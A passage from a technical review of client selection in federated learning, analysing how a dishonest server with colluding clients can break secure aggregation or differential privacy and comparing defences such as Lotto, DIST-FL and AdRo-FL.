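| Server-held test data (FedGreed) | None, but it limits visible harm from planted data | Up to 19 passes over the server's examples per round for 10 participants | No |
| Reputation by round (FPP) | None, but it makes repeated harm less likely | Nine clients test the model for every six that train | Yes, if reported losses are true |
| Truthful auctions | None, but they weaken the financial motive to lie | No standard comparison | Yes, if payments don't depend on individual updates |
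| Trusted hardware | Authentic and correctly computed | Varies by device | Yes |
| Proof of a low loss (ZKP-FedEval) | None for the loss itself, only a correct comparison with the limit | 0.1 to 0.5 seconds per proof | Yes |
| Proof of similarity (Veri-CS-FL) | Correctly computed score, but not training | 128 bytes per proof, timed only for small models | No |
| Proof of training on committed data | Correctly computed | Not given by Wang and colleagues | Possible in principle |

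## Servers that choose colluding clients

A client that lies about its loss or speed only improves its chances of selection. A dishonest server can simply select whichever clients it likes, which undermines the protocols that are supposed to protect clients from the server:

1. Secure aggregation and distributed differential privacy protect a client only if enough of the other participants in its round are honest.
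2. The server picks the participants.
3. An honest population therefore doesn't guarantee an honest round.

If 1,000 of 100,000 clients collude with the server, a uniformly random draw of 100 participants has less than a 1 in 10^50 chance of including 40 or more colluding clients. A server that chooses participants freely can include 40, or even 99, in any round.

The server's operator can also run fake clients as accomplices. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* that Google researchers once added 189 fake devices to Gboard's training for a research project, enough to fill a round of 100 clients but not one of several hundred.

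### How many accomplices break secure aggregation

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Marcedone, Kreuter and colleagues, 2017) proves its protocol secure even against a malicious server. But the protocol tolerates only a limited number of colluding participants because of how it handles dropouts.

Each participant splits the key to its pairwise masks into pieces, called shares, and distributes them among the participants. Any t shares are enough to rebuild the key, so the others can recover the masks if that participant drops out.

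A server could abuse this by receiving a participant's masked update, pretending that it dropped out and asking the others for their shares of its pairwise key. To prevent this, each participant adds a second, personal mask and splits the key to that mask into shares too. The others reveal shares of the pairwise key if the participant dropped out, or of the personal key if it finished, but never both, so one mask always stays on the update.

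Accomplices will reveal both. Suppose a round has 100 participants, t is 70 and 40 participants are accomplices. The server tells 30 honest participants that the target dropped out and the other 30 that it finished. Each group reveals 30 shares of a different key. With the accomplices' 40, the server has 70 shares of each key, so it can remove both masks and read the target's update. With only 39 accomplices, it would need 31 honest participants in each group, or 62 in total, and there are only 61. For s participants, Jiang and colleagues give the general rule:

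accomplices needed = 2t − s

Raising t to 90 would double the number of accomplices the server needs, to 80. But the round would fail if more than 10 participants dropped out, which could happen often when 6% to 10% drop out on average. With t at 51, two accomplices would be enough. Larger rounds are also harder to attack. In a round of 6,500 phones, the smallest that Xu and colleagues used for Gboard, the server would need 2,600 accomplices if t were 70% of the round.

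### When accomplices leave out their noise

Even if too few clients collude to break secure aggregation, they can weaken distributed differential privacy by leaving out their shares of the noise. If 40% of participants do this, the total noise has 60% of its intended variance.

Jiang and colleagues measured the effect on a handwriting model trained by 700 clients, with 70 participants in each of 50 rounds. The planned privacy budget was an ε of 6, but with 40% of participants dishonest, training had used an ε of 11.8 by the last round. An ε of 6 is already a loose limit, since it allows one client's data to change the probability of a result by a factor of about 400. An ε of 11.8 raises that factor to about 130,000.

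If the server freely chooses 200 participants per round from 200,000 clients, 1,000 of them accomplices, the calculated ε rises to 265, which makes the privacy guarantee meaningless in practice. With selection protected by Lotto, ε would be 1.8.

If accomplices fill every place but the target's, the target's own share is the only noise left. The standard deviation of that share is about a tenth of what the client would need to protect itself alone in a round of 100, and about 3% in a round of 1,000. Larger rounds require more accomplices, but they leave the target with less protection if the server can find enough.

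Boenisch and colleagues tested how much of a target's data such a round exposes. Their server also altered the shared model so that the updates would reveal individual training examples more clearly. Each of the 50 participants trained on 20 photos, and the fake ones sent updates of zero:

| Honest participants, including the target | Share of the target's photos the server could isolate |
|---|---|
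| 1 | 87% |
| 5 | 63% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 30 | 13% |
| 40 | 0% |

The isolated photos were noisy and some were hard to recognise, but the server could often extract several copies of the same photo and average them to get a clearer one. Even a minority of honest participants reduced the leak considerably, because their updates overlapped with the target's in the sum.

### The biased selection attack

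Nguyen, Thai and colleagues (2022), in *Blockchain-based Secure Client Selection in Federated Learning*, introduced the term "biased selection attack" for an attack in which a server manipulates client selection to learn one client's update. They describe one version with accomplices and one without.

A server with accomplices among the clients can find another client's update by subtraction. In the earlier example of secure aggregation, three phones had updates of 5, 2 and 4, and the server saw only the sum, 11. If the second and third phones are accomplices, they send the server their updates, and it subtracts them from 11 to get the first phone's update, 5. The server doesn't have to remove any masks, so raising t doesn't prevent the attack. The server needs enough accomplices to fill the rest of the round, and a target that is online and can't check who else is taking part.

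Proofs of honest training wouldn't prevent this. Boenisch and colleagues explain that accomplices can train exactly as instructed and prove it, and the server can still subtract their updates.

Without accomplices, the server compares two rounds. It selects all three phones and gets 11, then selects only the second and third and gets 6. The difference is again 5, provided the other two phones send the same updates both times. Hossain, Aljoby and colleagues (2025), in *AdRo-FL*, list the conditions for this version:

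- The server sends out the same model in both rounds, or waits until training has almost stopped changing it.
- The other clients keep the same data and training method.

The other clients must also be available twice. Gboard phones have a timer that makes them wait at least a day between rounds, which would prevent an immediate repeat.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this version with 50 clients, each holding about 1,000 CIFAR-10 photos, and six participants per round. After 100 ordinary rounds, the server used two more to estimate the target's model. It then guessed whether particular photos had been in the target's training data and was right 74.3% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

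In rounds this small, only five other updates had to cancel out, and the clients added no noise. Under distributed differential privacy, honest participants would add their full noise in both rounds, so the difference would reveal much less. A server with colluding clients doesn't have this problem.

Comparing the sums from different rounds can expose individual updates even if the server selects clients honestly. If the first and second phones' updates add up to 7, the second and third phones' to 6, and the first and third phones' to 9, the updates must be 5, 2 and 4. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (So, Güler and colleagues, 2021) treats each round's sum as an equation and shows that random selection can provide enough equations to work out every client's model after about as many rounds as there are clients.

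That result assumes that the clients' models don't change between rounds and that a sizeable fraction of clients takes part in each round. It is a realistic concern for a few dozen organisations late in training, but not for the Gboard model, which had 3,000 rounds and 1.5 million users.

### Why informed selection hides the attack

Under random selection, everyone knows what each client's chance of taking part should be. If each round selects 100 clients from a population of 100,000, a client that trains twice has only about a one-in-ten chance of sharing its second round with anyone from its first. If clients had permanent public identities, a client that kept seeing the same participants would have strong evidence of manipulation.

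The same pattern is normal under informed selection. Oort brings back high scorers for up to 10 turns, so a server could explain a suspicious group by saying that the clients in it had high losses and replied quickly. To check this, a client would need the losses and response times of all the others, but it can communicate with them only through the server.

Colluding clients can also qualify for selection on merit. Jiang and colleagues note that an attacker could give them better data or faster hardware instead of falsifying their measurements. Fake clients in a data centre, for example, could easily be faster than most phones. The server would then be following its published rule when it selected them, so even an auditor with access to every score would find nothing wrong.

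### Running the server in trusted hardware

One remedy is to run the server's program in trusted hardware too. This hides individual updates from the operator and lets clients check that the program contains a fair selection rule.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DIST-FL*, found that this doesn't by itself stop biased selection, because the operator still controls the network and storage around the protected program. It can interfere in two ways:

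- It can block messages. The program selects clients fairly, but it receives only the updates that the operator lets through.
- It can roll back the program to an earlier saved state and make it draw participants again until the result suits the operator.

If only 1% of clients are dishonest, redrawing the sample alone won't produce 40 colluding clients out of 100, but it can easily keep a particular client out. Blocking messages is more dangerous to privacy if the program has no minimum number of updates, because the operator can let through a single client's update, and the "sum" is then that update.

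Rolling back also lets the operator combine the same updates twice, once with the target's update and once without it. For the three phones, the average is 3.67 with the first phone and 3 without it, so its update is 3 × 3.67 − 2 × 3, or about 5. Because the updates are the same in both runs, the subtraction works even while the model is still changing quickly.

Wu and colleagues measured the damage to accuracy but not the loss of privacy. On CIFAR-10, an operator who blocked clients with photos of trucks cut the model's accuracy on trucks to 12.5%. With their own system, DIST-FL, accuracy on trucks was 84.0%.

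DIST-FL replaces the single server with several, each with trusted hardware, and assumes that a majority are honest. Suppose there are five servers and at most two are malicious:

1. The servers record a random number in a shared ledger that no one can rewrite. They all use it to calculate the same list of participants, so rolling back one server can't change the draw.
2. Participants send their encrypted updates to the servers. One server acts as leader and announces which updates it has received.
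3. The other servers send the leader any updates it is missing. It may combine them only after three servers have confirmed the list, so at least one of those three is honest.
4. The ledger also records the result, which prevents the leader from running the same round again with different updates.

Training took about 2,350 seconds, compared with 1,210 for a single server in trusted hardware, and reached almost the same accuracy.

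The design requires an honest majority among the five servers, which may not exist if one company runs them all. It also depends on an identity check to keep out fake clients, so it doesn't address an operator that can create them. If the program used an informed rule, it would still have to rely on the scores that clients report.

*Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2025) describes a system that needs only one server with trusted hardware. In each round, a random group of clients checks that the program on that hardware is using the latest state, and the program releases no result until they approve. Because the group is random, a malicious server can't count on colluding clients being in it. Its chance of getting a false state approved can be as low as 1 in 100 million.

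Their system protects a type of differential privacy in which the noise in one round partly cancels the noise in others. The cancellation makes the model more accurate, but a server that can secretly repeat a round with different participants may be able to work out the earlier noise and recover past updates.

Wu and colleagues also rate five earlier systems with trusted hardware as vulnerable to biased selection. One is Google's, which Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) describe in *Confidential Federated Computations*. That rating is too harsh with respect to privacy. Eichner and colleagues consider an operator that fakes every user except the target. Even then, the target keeps its full differential privacy, because the protected program adds all the noise itself. A ledger also limits how often the program can use each upload.

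The operator could still distort the model by leaving people out. The guarantee also depends on the hardware, and Eichner and colleagues don't claim to protect against processor flaws or attacks that infer secrets from timing and memory access.

### Does the server have a motive?

A server can spy on a client without harming the model it is paying to train. It could isolate one person's update in one round out of 3,000 and run the rest honestly, and the finished model would be practically unaffected. Boenisch and colleagues call such a server "occasionally malicious". A common objection is that a server has no reason to sabotage its own model. Jiang and colleagues accept this with respect to accuracy, but it does not rule out spying.

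A few colluding employees could carry out the attack even if the company as a whole is honest. Boenisch and colleagues cite research that a change to a company's code often needs approval from only two or three employees. A company that wants to protect its reputation therefore has its own reason to make biased selection impossible.

A stronger objection is that the company running the server often writes the app as well. It could read what people type by changing the keyboard app to send the text directly, without using colluding clients. Protecting client selection adds little against such a company unless outsiders can inspect the app, which is why Boenisch and colleagues recommend publishing its code. The protection helps more when the attacker controls the server but not the clients' software, as a rogue employee might, or when the clients are hospitals that run their own software.

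## Random selection from a filtered pool

Jiang and colleagues designed Lotto to guard against dishonest servers. It keeps part of the benefit of informed selection by letting the server first remove the clients with the worst speed or data, a step called pool refinement. Lotto then picks participants from the remaining clients in a random draw that the server can't control. The aim is to keep the share of dishonest participants close to the share of dishonest clients in the whole population.

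### A draw that other clients can check

In Lotto, each client makes its own draw, so the others need evidence that it didn't cheat. A verifiable random function provides that evidence. It combines the client's secret key with a public input, such as the round number, and produces a random-looking number and a proof. Anyone with the client's public key can use the proof to check the number without learning the secret key.

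Suppose the numbers run from 0 to 1 and clients that draw a number below 0.001 take part. A client that draws 0.4 can't claim it drew 0.0004, and drawing again with the same key and input gives 0.4 again. *RFC 9381*, a technical specification of these functions, calls this property uniqueness, meaning that nobody can feasibly find valid proofs of two different numbers for the same key and input.

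A client could still cheat by choosing a favourable key. Nguyen and colleagues describe this attack on a simple protocol in which the registered public keys and the round number determine who takes part. The server's accomplices wait until all honest clients have registered, then try keys until they find ones that will be selected. If the chance of selection is 0.1%, an accomplice needs about 1,000 tries on average to find a key that will be selected in a given round. *VRF* (2021), a draft of the specification, warns that the numbers are guaranteed to look random only if the keys were generated in a trustworthy way.

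Nguyen and colleagues prevent the attack by taking the input from a blockchain, a shared public ledger that produces new random values nobody can predict at registration. *Mitigating Bias in Client Selection for Federated Learning Using Verifiable Random Functions* (2025) avoids the delay and energy use of a blockchain by having the server and clients exchange short random numbers to create the input. Lotto keeps the round number as its input but has a key authority generate the clients' keys, so clients can't choose their own. The authority communicates with clients directly, not through the server.

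### One round of Lotto

Suppose a population has 100,000 clients, all registered with the key authority, and the server wants 100 participants:

1. The server excludes the worst 20% of clients, which leaves a pool of 80,000. It announces the round number and the size of the pool.
2. Each client in the pool checks that the pool isn't smaller than an agreed minimum and that the round number is new to it.
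3. Each client draws its number. It becomes a candidate if the number is below 1.3 × 100 / 80,000, or 0.001625, and sends the server its number and proof. On average, this gives 130 candidates.
4. The server picks 100 of the candidates at random and sends each of them the full list of participants, with everyone's numbers and proofs.
5. Each participant checks that it is on the list, that the list has exactly 100 names and that every number is valid and below the limit.
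6. Each participant signs the list and the round number. The server passes on the signatures, and each participant checks that the others signed the same list.

A participant withdraws if any check fails. The signatures stop the server from showing different lists to different participants.

The factor of 1.3 makes it likely that enough clients win the draw. If the server aimed for an average of 100 candidates, it would get fewer than 100 almost half the time. With an average of 130, it falls short in less than 1% of rounds.

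The minimum pool size stops the server from inflating everyone's chances. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 clients are accomplices and the server falsely announces a pool of 1,000. The limit rises to 0.13, and about 130 accomplices become candidates along with thousands of honest clients. The server could then fill all 100 places with accomplices. If clients require a pool of at least 80,000, only about 1.6 accomplices become candidates on average.

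Lotto relies on secure aggregation alone to make the server use the same participants for the rest of the round. Honest participants use the public keys on the checked list to set up their masks, so they won't share secrets with anyone the server adds later. Jiang and colleagues leave other privacy methods as an open problem.

They also tested a version in which the server calculates the draw from clients' public keys. This version gives the same protection in a single round, but the server can work out in advance which clients will win most often. The server can then keep one of them whenever it trims the candidates, which exposes that client's data more often. In the earlier example with 200,000 clients, this raises ε from 1.8 to 2.3.

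### The limit on accomplices

The server can favor its accomplices when it trims the candidates. With 130 candidates for 100 places, it can discard 30 honest clients and keep every accomplice. This raises the accomplices' average share to at most 1.3 times their share of the pool.

Jiang and colleagues also limit the chance of an unusually bad round. In this formula, the pool has n clients, of which c are dishonest, and x of the s participants are dishonest:

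Pr(x / s > η × c / n) ≤ 1 − Σ (c choose i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(c − i)

The sum runs from i = 0 to η × c × s / n, rounded down, where η is how many times larger the dishonest share is than the base rate in the pool. A client becomes a candidate with probability p, which is at most 1.3 × s divided by the minimum pool size.

The formula treats each dishonest client as tossing a coin that lands on heads with probability p, and gives the chance of more than a chosen number of heads. It assumes that the server keeps every dishonest candidate.

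Suppose the pool has 200,000 clients, 1,000 of them dishonest, and each round has 200 participants. A fair draw would include one dishonest client on average, while a server that chooses freely can include more than 10 every round. Lotto allows an average of 1.3, and the chance of more than 10 is about 1.3 in 10 million.

The server also can't force a particular client into a round. In this example, a target has at most a 0.13% chance of being selected for each round, or about four rounds in 3,000. To isolate the target's update, the server needs enough colluding clients to be selected for the same round.

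However, the formula assumes that the round number is fixed in advance, and Lotto's published checks require only that the number is new. Accomplices can share their secret keys, so the server could calculate their draws for many unused numbers and announce the best one. In this example, it would need to try about 8 million numbers to find one that lets in more than 10 accomplices. Finding one that lets in 80, enough to break secure aggregation in a round of 200 with a 70% threshold, would still be infeasible. Clients could prevent the search by insisting on consecutive numbers or, as Nguyen and colleagues do, by using an input that the server can't choose.

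### When the server removes only honest clients

Pool refinement gives a dishonest server another opportunity, since clients can check the size of the pool but not who was left out. An honest filter that ignores honesty would leave the dishonest share unchanged on average. In the worst case, the server removes only honest clients:

dishonest share of the pool = dishonest share of the population / (1 − share excluded)

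Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 clients are dishonest, a base rate of 5%. The last column includes the effect of discarding only honest candidates:

| Population excluded | Clients left | Dishonest share of the pool | Highest average share of a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100,000 | 5% | 6.5% |
| 20% | 80,000 | 6.25% | 8.1% |
| 75% | 25,000 | 20% | 26% |

Jiang and colleagues suggest setting the highest acceptable share of dishonest clients, then excluding as many clients as that limit allows. If developers accept 20%, they can exclude 75% of this population. But they should multiply the pool's dishonest share by 1.3 before deciding, because participants are exposed to the dishonest share of the round rather than the pool.

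The number of accomplices also varies from round to round. In a round of 100 participants with a 70% threshold, 40 accomplices can break secure aggregation. If the server excludes 75% of the population, the chance of getting at least 40 is at most about 0.6% per round, or roughly 19 rounds in 3,000. If it excludes 20%, the chance is less than one in a trillion. In a round of 1,000 with the same threshold, the server needs 400 accomplices, and the chance of getting them is negligible even if it excludes 75%.

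Limiting accomplices doesn't guarantee every honest client a turn. Nguyen and colleagues want a secure protocol to select all honest clients with almost equal probability, which they call anti-targeting. Lotto sets only a maximum probability, because the server can always leave a client out of the pool or discard it as a candidate. The server could bias the model by excluding clients in these ways. Wu and colleagues pointed out in June 2026 that a server doesn't need to know which clients hold which data to do this, because it can exclude different groups and compare the resulting models.

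Lotto is meant to prevent spying, not sabotage of this kind.

### Tests with 700 clients

Jiang and colleagues ran Lotto on Amazon's cloud, with a separate machine for each of 700 clients and 70 participants per round. Each client's connection was limited to 44 megabits per second, an average speed for mobile devices. For informed selection, they excluded clients that were among the worst 20% for speed or for data quality, as measured by the two parts of Oort's score. The table compares the time to reach each target:

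| Dataset | Target | Lotto compared with random selection | Lotto compared with Oort |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 69.8% accuracy | 2.1 times as fast | 1.1 times as fast |
| OpenImage (photos) | 27.6% accuracy | 3.0 times as fast | About equal |
| Reddit (text) | Perplexity of 1,010 | 1.6 times as fast | 1.1 times as fast |

So a simple filter sped up training as much as Oort's detailed ranking. The runs lasted only 50 or 100 rounds, though, and the OpenImage target was low, so they don't show how the finished models would compare.

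Oort also had a small population to choose from. With 70 places for 700 clients, it had to accept a tenth of them, even if it picked only the best. Among a million clients, Oort could be far more selective, while a random draw from the best 80% would give much the same mix as it did with 700. Lotto's results may therefore fall behind Oort's in large populations, but Jiang and colleagues didn't test this.

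The security checks themselves took little time. Compared with unprotected random selection, Lotto's random draw lengthened the average round from 3.46 to 3.82 minutes on FEMNIST and from 5.65 to 6.23 minutes on OpenImage, about 10% in both cases. On Reddit, rounds were slightly shorter with Lotto, probably by chance. Compared with Oort, Lotto's informed version lengthened rounds by at most about 5% with 700 clients and 10% with 400.

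Participants were occupied for up to 40% longer because they had to make the draw and wait for the checks. They did this in parallel, so the round was hardly any longer. Network traffic rose by less than 1%. On Reddit, exchanging the model took 6.56 gigabytes per round, while Lotto's extra messages took only 1.3 megabytes.

### Or, And and Joint filters

Oort measures both speed and data quality, so the server has to decide what counts as a bad client. Jiang and colleagues compared three filters, each with a threshold of 20%:

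- Or excludes a client if it is in the worst 20% for speed or for data quality.
- And excludes a client only if it is in the worst 20% for both.
- Joint excludes the 20% with the lowest combined utility scores.

The Or rule excludes a slow client with very useful data, while the And rule keeps it. The Joint rule keeps it only if the value of its data outweighs the penalty for slowness.

The Or filter did best on all three datasets. The Joint filter also beat random selection on all three, but the And filter did not on some, including FEMNIST. The And filter had little effect because it excluded at most 5% of clients. Speed and data quality were independent in these tests, so a client in the worst fifth for one had only about a one-in-five chance of being in the worst fifth for the other.

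The same independence means that Or excluded far more clients than Joint. If 20% of clients fail each test and at most 5% fail both, Or removes 35% to 40% of them, while Joint removed only 20%. Or's lead may therefore come from excluding more clients rather than from using a better criterion. A fairer test would have set Joint to exclude about 36% of clients.

Random selection from a filtered pool also needs a larger safety margin than its threshold suggests. If 5% of clients are dishonest and the filter excludes 36% of the population, dishonest clients can make up, in the worst case, 7.8% of the pool and 10.2% of an average round. The minimum pool size has to account for how many clients the filter actually removes.

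All clients in the pool are equally likely to be drawn, so Lotto spreads turns more evenly than a rule that repeatedly picks the highest scorers. It also limits what a client can gain by lying. A client that would otherwise fail the filter can lie to get into the pool, but a higher score won't improve its chances further. When the filter excludes 36% of clients, each client in the pool gets about 1.6 times as many turns as under plain random selection.

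If Or excluded the same 36% of clients every round, they would get no turns, and Jain's index, which measures how equally turns are spread, couldn't exceed 0.64. In practice, some would return as their losses changed, but a phone with a slow processor could remain excluded throughout training. Jiang and colleagues' tests can't show how much this harms the model when slow phones hold different data from fast ones.

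### Populations with few bad clients

Pool refinement works best when most clients are good enough and a few are very bad. Removing those few fixes most of the problem, and it hardly matters which of the remaining clients train.

Jiang and colleagues' tests had this pattern because the researchers simulated the response times with a Zipf distribution, in which a few values are extremely large, using an exponent of 1.2. If the slowest of 700 clients takes 1,000 seconds, the second slowest takes 435, the tenth slowest 63 and the 141st slowest only 2.6. Removing the slowest 20%, or 140 clients, therefore eliminates almost all the waiting.

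Real response times also have a long tail, but probably a less extreme one. In Hard and colleagues' measurements of real devices, the 99th percentile of training time is about 10 times the median, compared with more than 100 times in the simulated distribution. With the measured times, delays would be shorter under both random selection and Oort, and the gain from removing slow clients would be smaller.

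Refinement helps much less if most clients are bad. Suppose only 10% of a population has useful data. Excluding the worst 20% raises the useful share to 12.5%, so random selection still picks mostly clients without useful data. To raise the useful share to 50%, the server would have to exclude 80% of the population. If 5% of the original population were dishonest, those clients could then make up 25% of the pool. Oort could instead concentrate on the useful 10%. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and consider it necessary for security.

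### Quotas for trusted clusters in AdRo-FL

AdRo-FL, by Hossain and colleagues, tries to combine informed selection with protection against dishonest servers in two settings. In one, clients belong to trusted clusters, such as the branches of a company or the devices in a hospital. Each cluster has a head that relays messages and checks the server's choices.

The clients train and send their cluster's head a utility score. The server ranks clients by their scores and announces its selection. If it chooses fewer than C clients from a cluster, the head withholds all of them. Within this limit, the server can choose any clients, so the quota doesn't require a random draw.

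Suppose C is 2 and two clusters have two clients each. In one round, the server gets the sum of the updates from A1, A2, B1 and B2. It then requests the sum from everyone except A1, in order to subtract the new sum from the old one. Cluster A's head won't send A2's update alone, so the server gets only B1 + B2. Subtracting gives A1 + A2, which doesn't reveal A1's update.

A third client in cluster A is enough to defeat this protection. The server can select A1, A2 and A3 in one round and only A2 and A3 in the next, without changing its choices from cluster B. Both rounds meet the quota, and if the other clients send the same updates both times, the difference between the sums is A1's update. To prevent this, the head would have to compare rounds as well as count clients. Hossain and colleagues' test clusters had 4 to 16 clients each, so this case isn't unusual.

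The quota also has to be higher if some members of a cluster may collude with the server. When at most k of them do, Hossain and colleagues recommend a quota of k + 2, so that at least two honest updates remain mixed together. If each client instead colludes with probability φ, they look for the smallest C that meets this condition:

φ^C + C × φ^(C − 1) × (1 − φ) ≤ acceptable risk

The left side is the chance that no more than one of C clients is honest. For a 30% chance of collusion and an acceptable risk of 1%, the main text gives a quota of 12. The formula gives 7:

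- With C = 6, the risk is 0.0007 + 0.0102 = 1.09%, slightly too high.
- With C = 7, the risk is 0.0002 + 0.0036 = 0.38%, which is low enough.

The paper's own lookup table also gives 7. The difference matters because only three of the ten test clusters had at least 12 clients, while eight had at least 7.

Even the correct result assumes that the C selected clients are a random sample of the cluster, which is doubtful because the server makes the selection and knows its accomplices. In a cluster of 15 with a quota of 7, the server can select the target and six accomplices, so it needs only six of the target's 14 fellow members to collude. If each colludes with a probability of 30%, there is a 22% chance that at least six do. A quota makes the attack harder, but the clients still need to be drawn at random by a process the server doesn't control.

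### Signed scores and a random draw

For clients that don't trust one another, AdRo-FL uses a filter and a draw, much as Lotto does:

1. Clients that expect to meet the upload deadline train and calculate a utility score from their loss, the size of their gradient and their number of examples.
2. They sign the score and send it to the server, which publishes a ranked list of all scores and signatures.
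3. Clients in the top 80% combine their scores into one long text, which serves as the input to a verifiable random function.
4. Each of them draws a number and takes part if it is below a set limit.

The limit depends on how many participants are needed to make it unlikely that only one of them is honest. For 100 clients, 10 of them colluding, and a maximum risk of 0.1%, Hossain and colleagues' formula requires five participants. The formula covers only the attack in which colluding clients fill every place but the target's, not the one in which a smaller group breaks secure aggregation by revealing key shares.

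The public list lets any client check that the server hasn't changed a score or ranked it wrongly. It also shows every client how well the model does on everyone else's data, which Oort reveals only to the server. The list gets long in large populations. An Ed25519 signature, the type Hossain and colleagues suggest, takes 64 bytes, so 100,000 of them take 6.4 megabytes. Compression hardly shrinks signatures because they look random.

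### AdRo-FL's criticisms of Lotto

Lotto's server could exclude honest clients from the pool, as Hossain and colleagues point out in their objection, but Jiang and colleagues' bound already assumes the worst case, in which every excluded client is honest. The minimum pool size limits how many clients the server can exclude.

A related objection is that Lotto's clients can't verify how the server chose the pool. AdRo-FL's signatures give clients more to check, but clients can still sign false scores. If 5% of clients collude and sign high scores, they all reach the top 80% and make up 6.25% of it. Colluding clients reach the same share in Lotto if the server excludes 20% of the population, all of them honest.

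The server could also leave honest clients' scores off AdRo-FL's list. An omitted client would notice, but the others would have no forged signature to detect and might assume it had missed the deadline. AdRo-FL's published protocol sets no minimum length for the list, so Lotto offers clearer protection against such omissions.

Hossain and colleagues also say that Lotto fails when most clients collude. Lotto is guaranteed only to keep the share of dishonest participants near their share of the population, and Jiang and colleagues state that secure aggregation needs an honest majority in the population. AdRo-FL's draw has the same weakness, and Hossain and colleagues assumed that 90% of clients were honest when they tested it.

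They also criticise the use of a predictable round number, which they argue would let a server create fake clients with keys that win in future rounds. Lotto's key authority prevents this by generating the keys itself. It also makes fake identities harder to create if it checks who is registering. Jiang and colleagues give the example of Hong Kong's postal service, which requires a personal ID for its digital certificates. The defence fails if the authority colludes with the server, so a company that runs the server shouldn't also run the authority.

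AdRo-FL's own input is unpredictable at registration, but accomplices can influence it just before the draw. The server can wait for all the honest scores and then have an accomplice sign many slightly different scores. Each version changes the input and gives every accomplice a new number. The server can use its accomplices' secret keys to calculate these numbers before publishing the version that suits it best.

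Suppose ten accomplices each have a 20% chance of being selected. On average, two will be. If the server tries about 1,200 versions of the input to the random selection, it can expect to find one that selects at least seven. An input that no participant can change, such as a value from a public ledger, would avoid this problem.

### Training before selection

AdRo-FL selects clients after they have trained, so the work of those that aren't selected is wasted. In the tests, 100 clients trained to fill 20 places, five times as much training as the round needed. With 100,000 clients and 100 places, it would be up to 1,000 times as much. Lotto's clients make the random draw before training, so only the selected clients train.

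Having every client train before selection also loses part of the time saved by leaving out slow clients. In the earlier example with ten clients, a round lasts 150 seconds if everyone takes part and 75 seconds without clients I and J. If all ten have to train before the server can rank them, the server waits 90 seconds for client I to download the model and train. The slowest upload among the others can then take another 20 seconds, so the round can last 110 seconds. A separate deadline for scores would shorten the wait, but AdRo-FL's deadline covers only the upload.

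Hossain and colleagues reduce the burden by having each client calculate a single update to the model instead of training for several passes. Every client still has to receive the model and process some examples in each round, which is a lot of work for a phone that is rarely selected.

Their results don't capture this cost, because they count rounds instead of hours. The table shows the version with signed scores:

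| Dataset and target accuracy | Rounds, random | Rounds, Oort | Rounds, AdRo-FL | Final accuracy, random | Final accuracy, Oort | Final accuracy, AdRo-FL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits), 90% | 77 | 112 | 74 | 98.2% | 97.2% | 98.2% |
| FMNIST (clothing), 85% | 980 | Not reached | 795 | 87.5% | 84.6% | 88.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (photos), 55% | 1,557 | 1,003 | 966 | 57.9% | 55.5% | 58.9% |
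| SVHN (house numbers), 85% | 627 | 1,158 | 643 | 88.5% | 85.5% | 88.0% |

AdRo-FL clearly beat random selection on the clothing images and photos, but not on the digits or house numbers. The figures for digits and clothing are identical, down to the round, to those for a cluster version of AdRo-FL that selects clients differently, so one set may be a copying error.

In their summary, Hossain and colleagues report a speedup of up to 1.85 times for AdRo-FL. That figure is the average reduction in rounds compared with random selection on CIFAR-10, when the server chose a fixed number of clients from each cluster. In the same test, AdRo-FL had the lowest final accuracy, 56.8%, against 58.2% for random selection and 61.4% for Oort.

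Hossain and colleagues also report that AdRo-FL used less energy. Their estimate covers only transmission, so it omits the energy that unselected clients used for training. AdRo-FL was also the only method that compressed its updates, to 8 bits per value. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the saving came from selection and how much from compression, which a server could also add to random selection or Oort.
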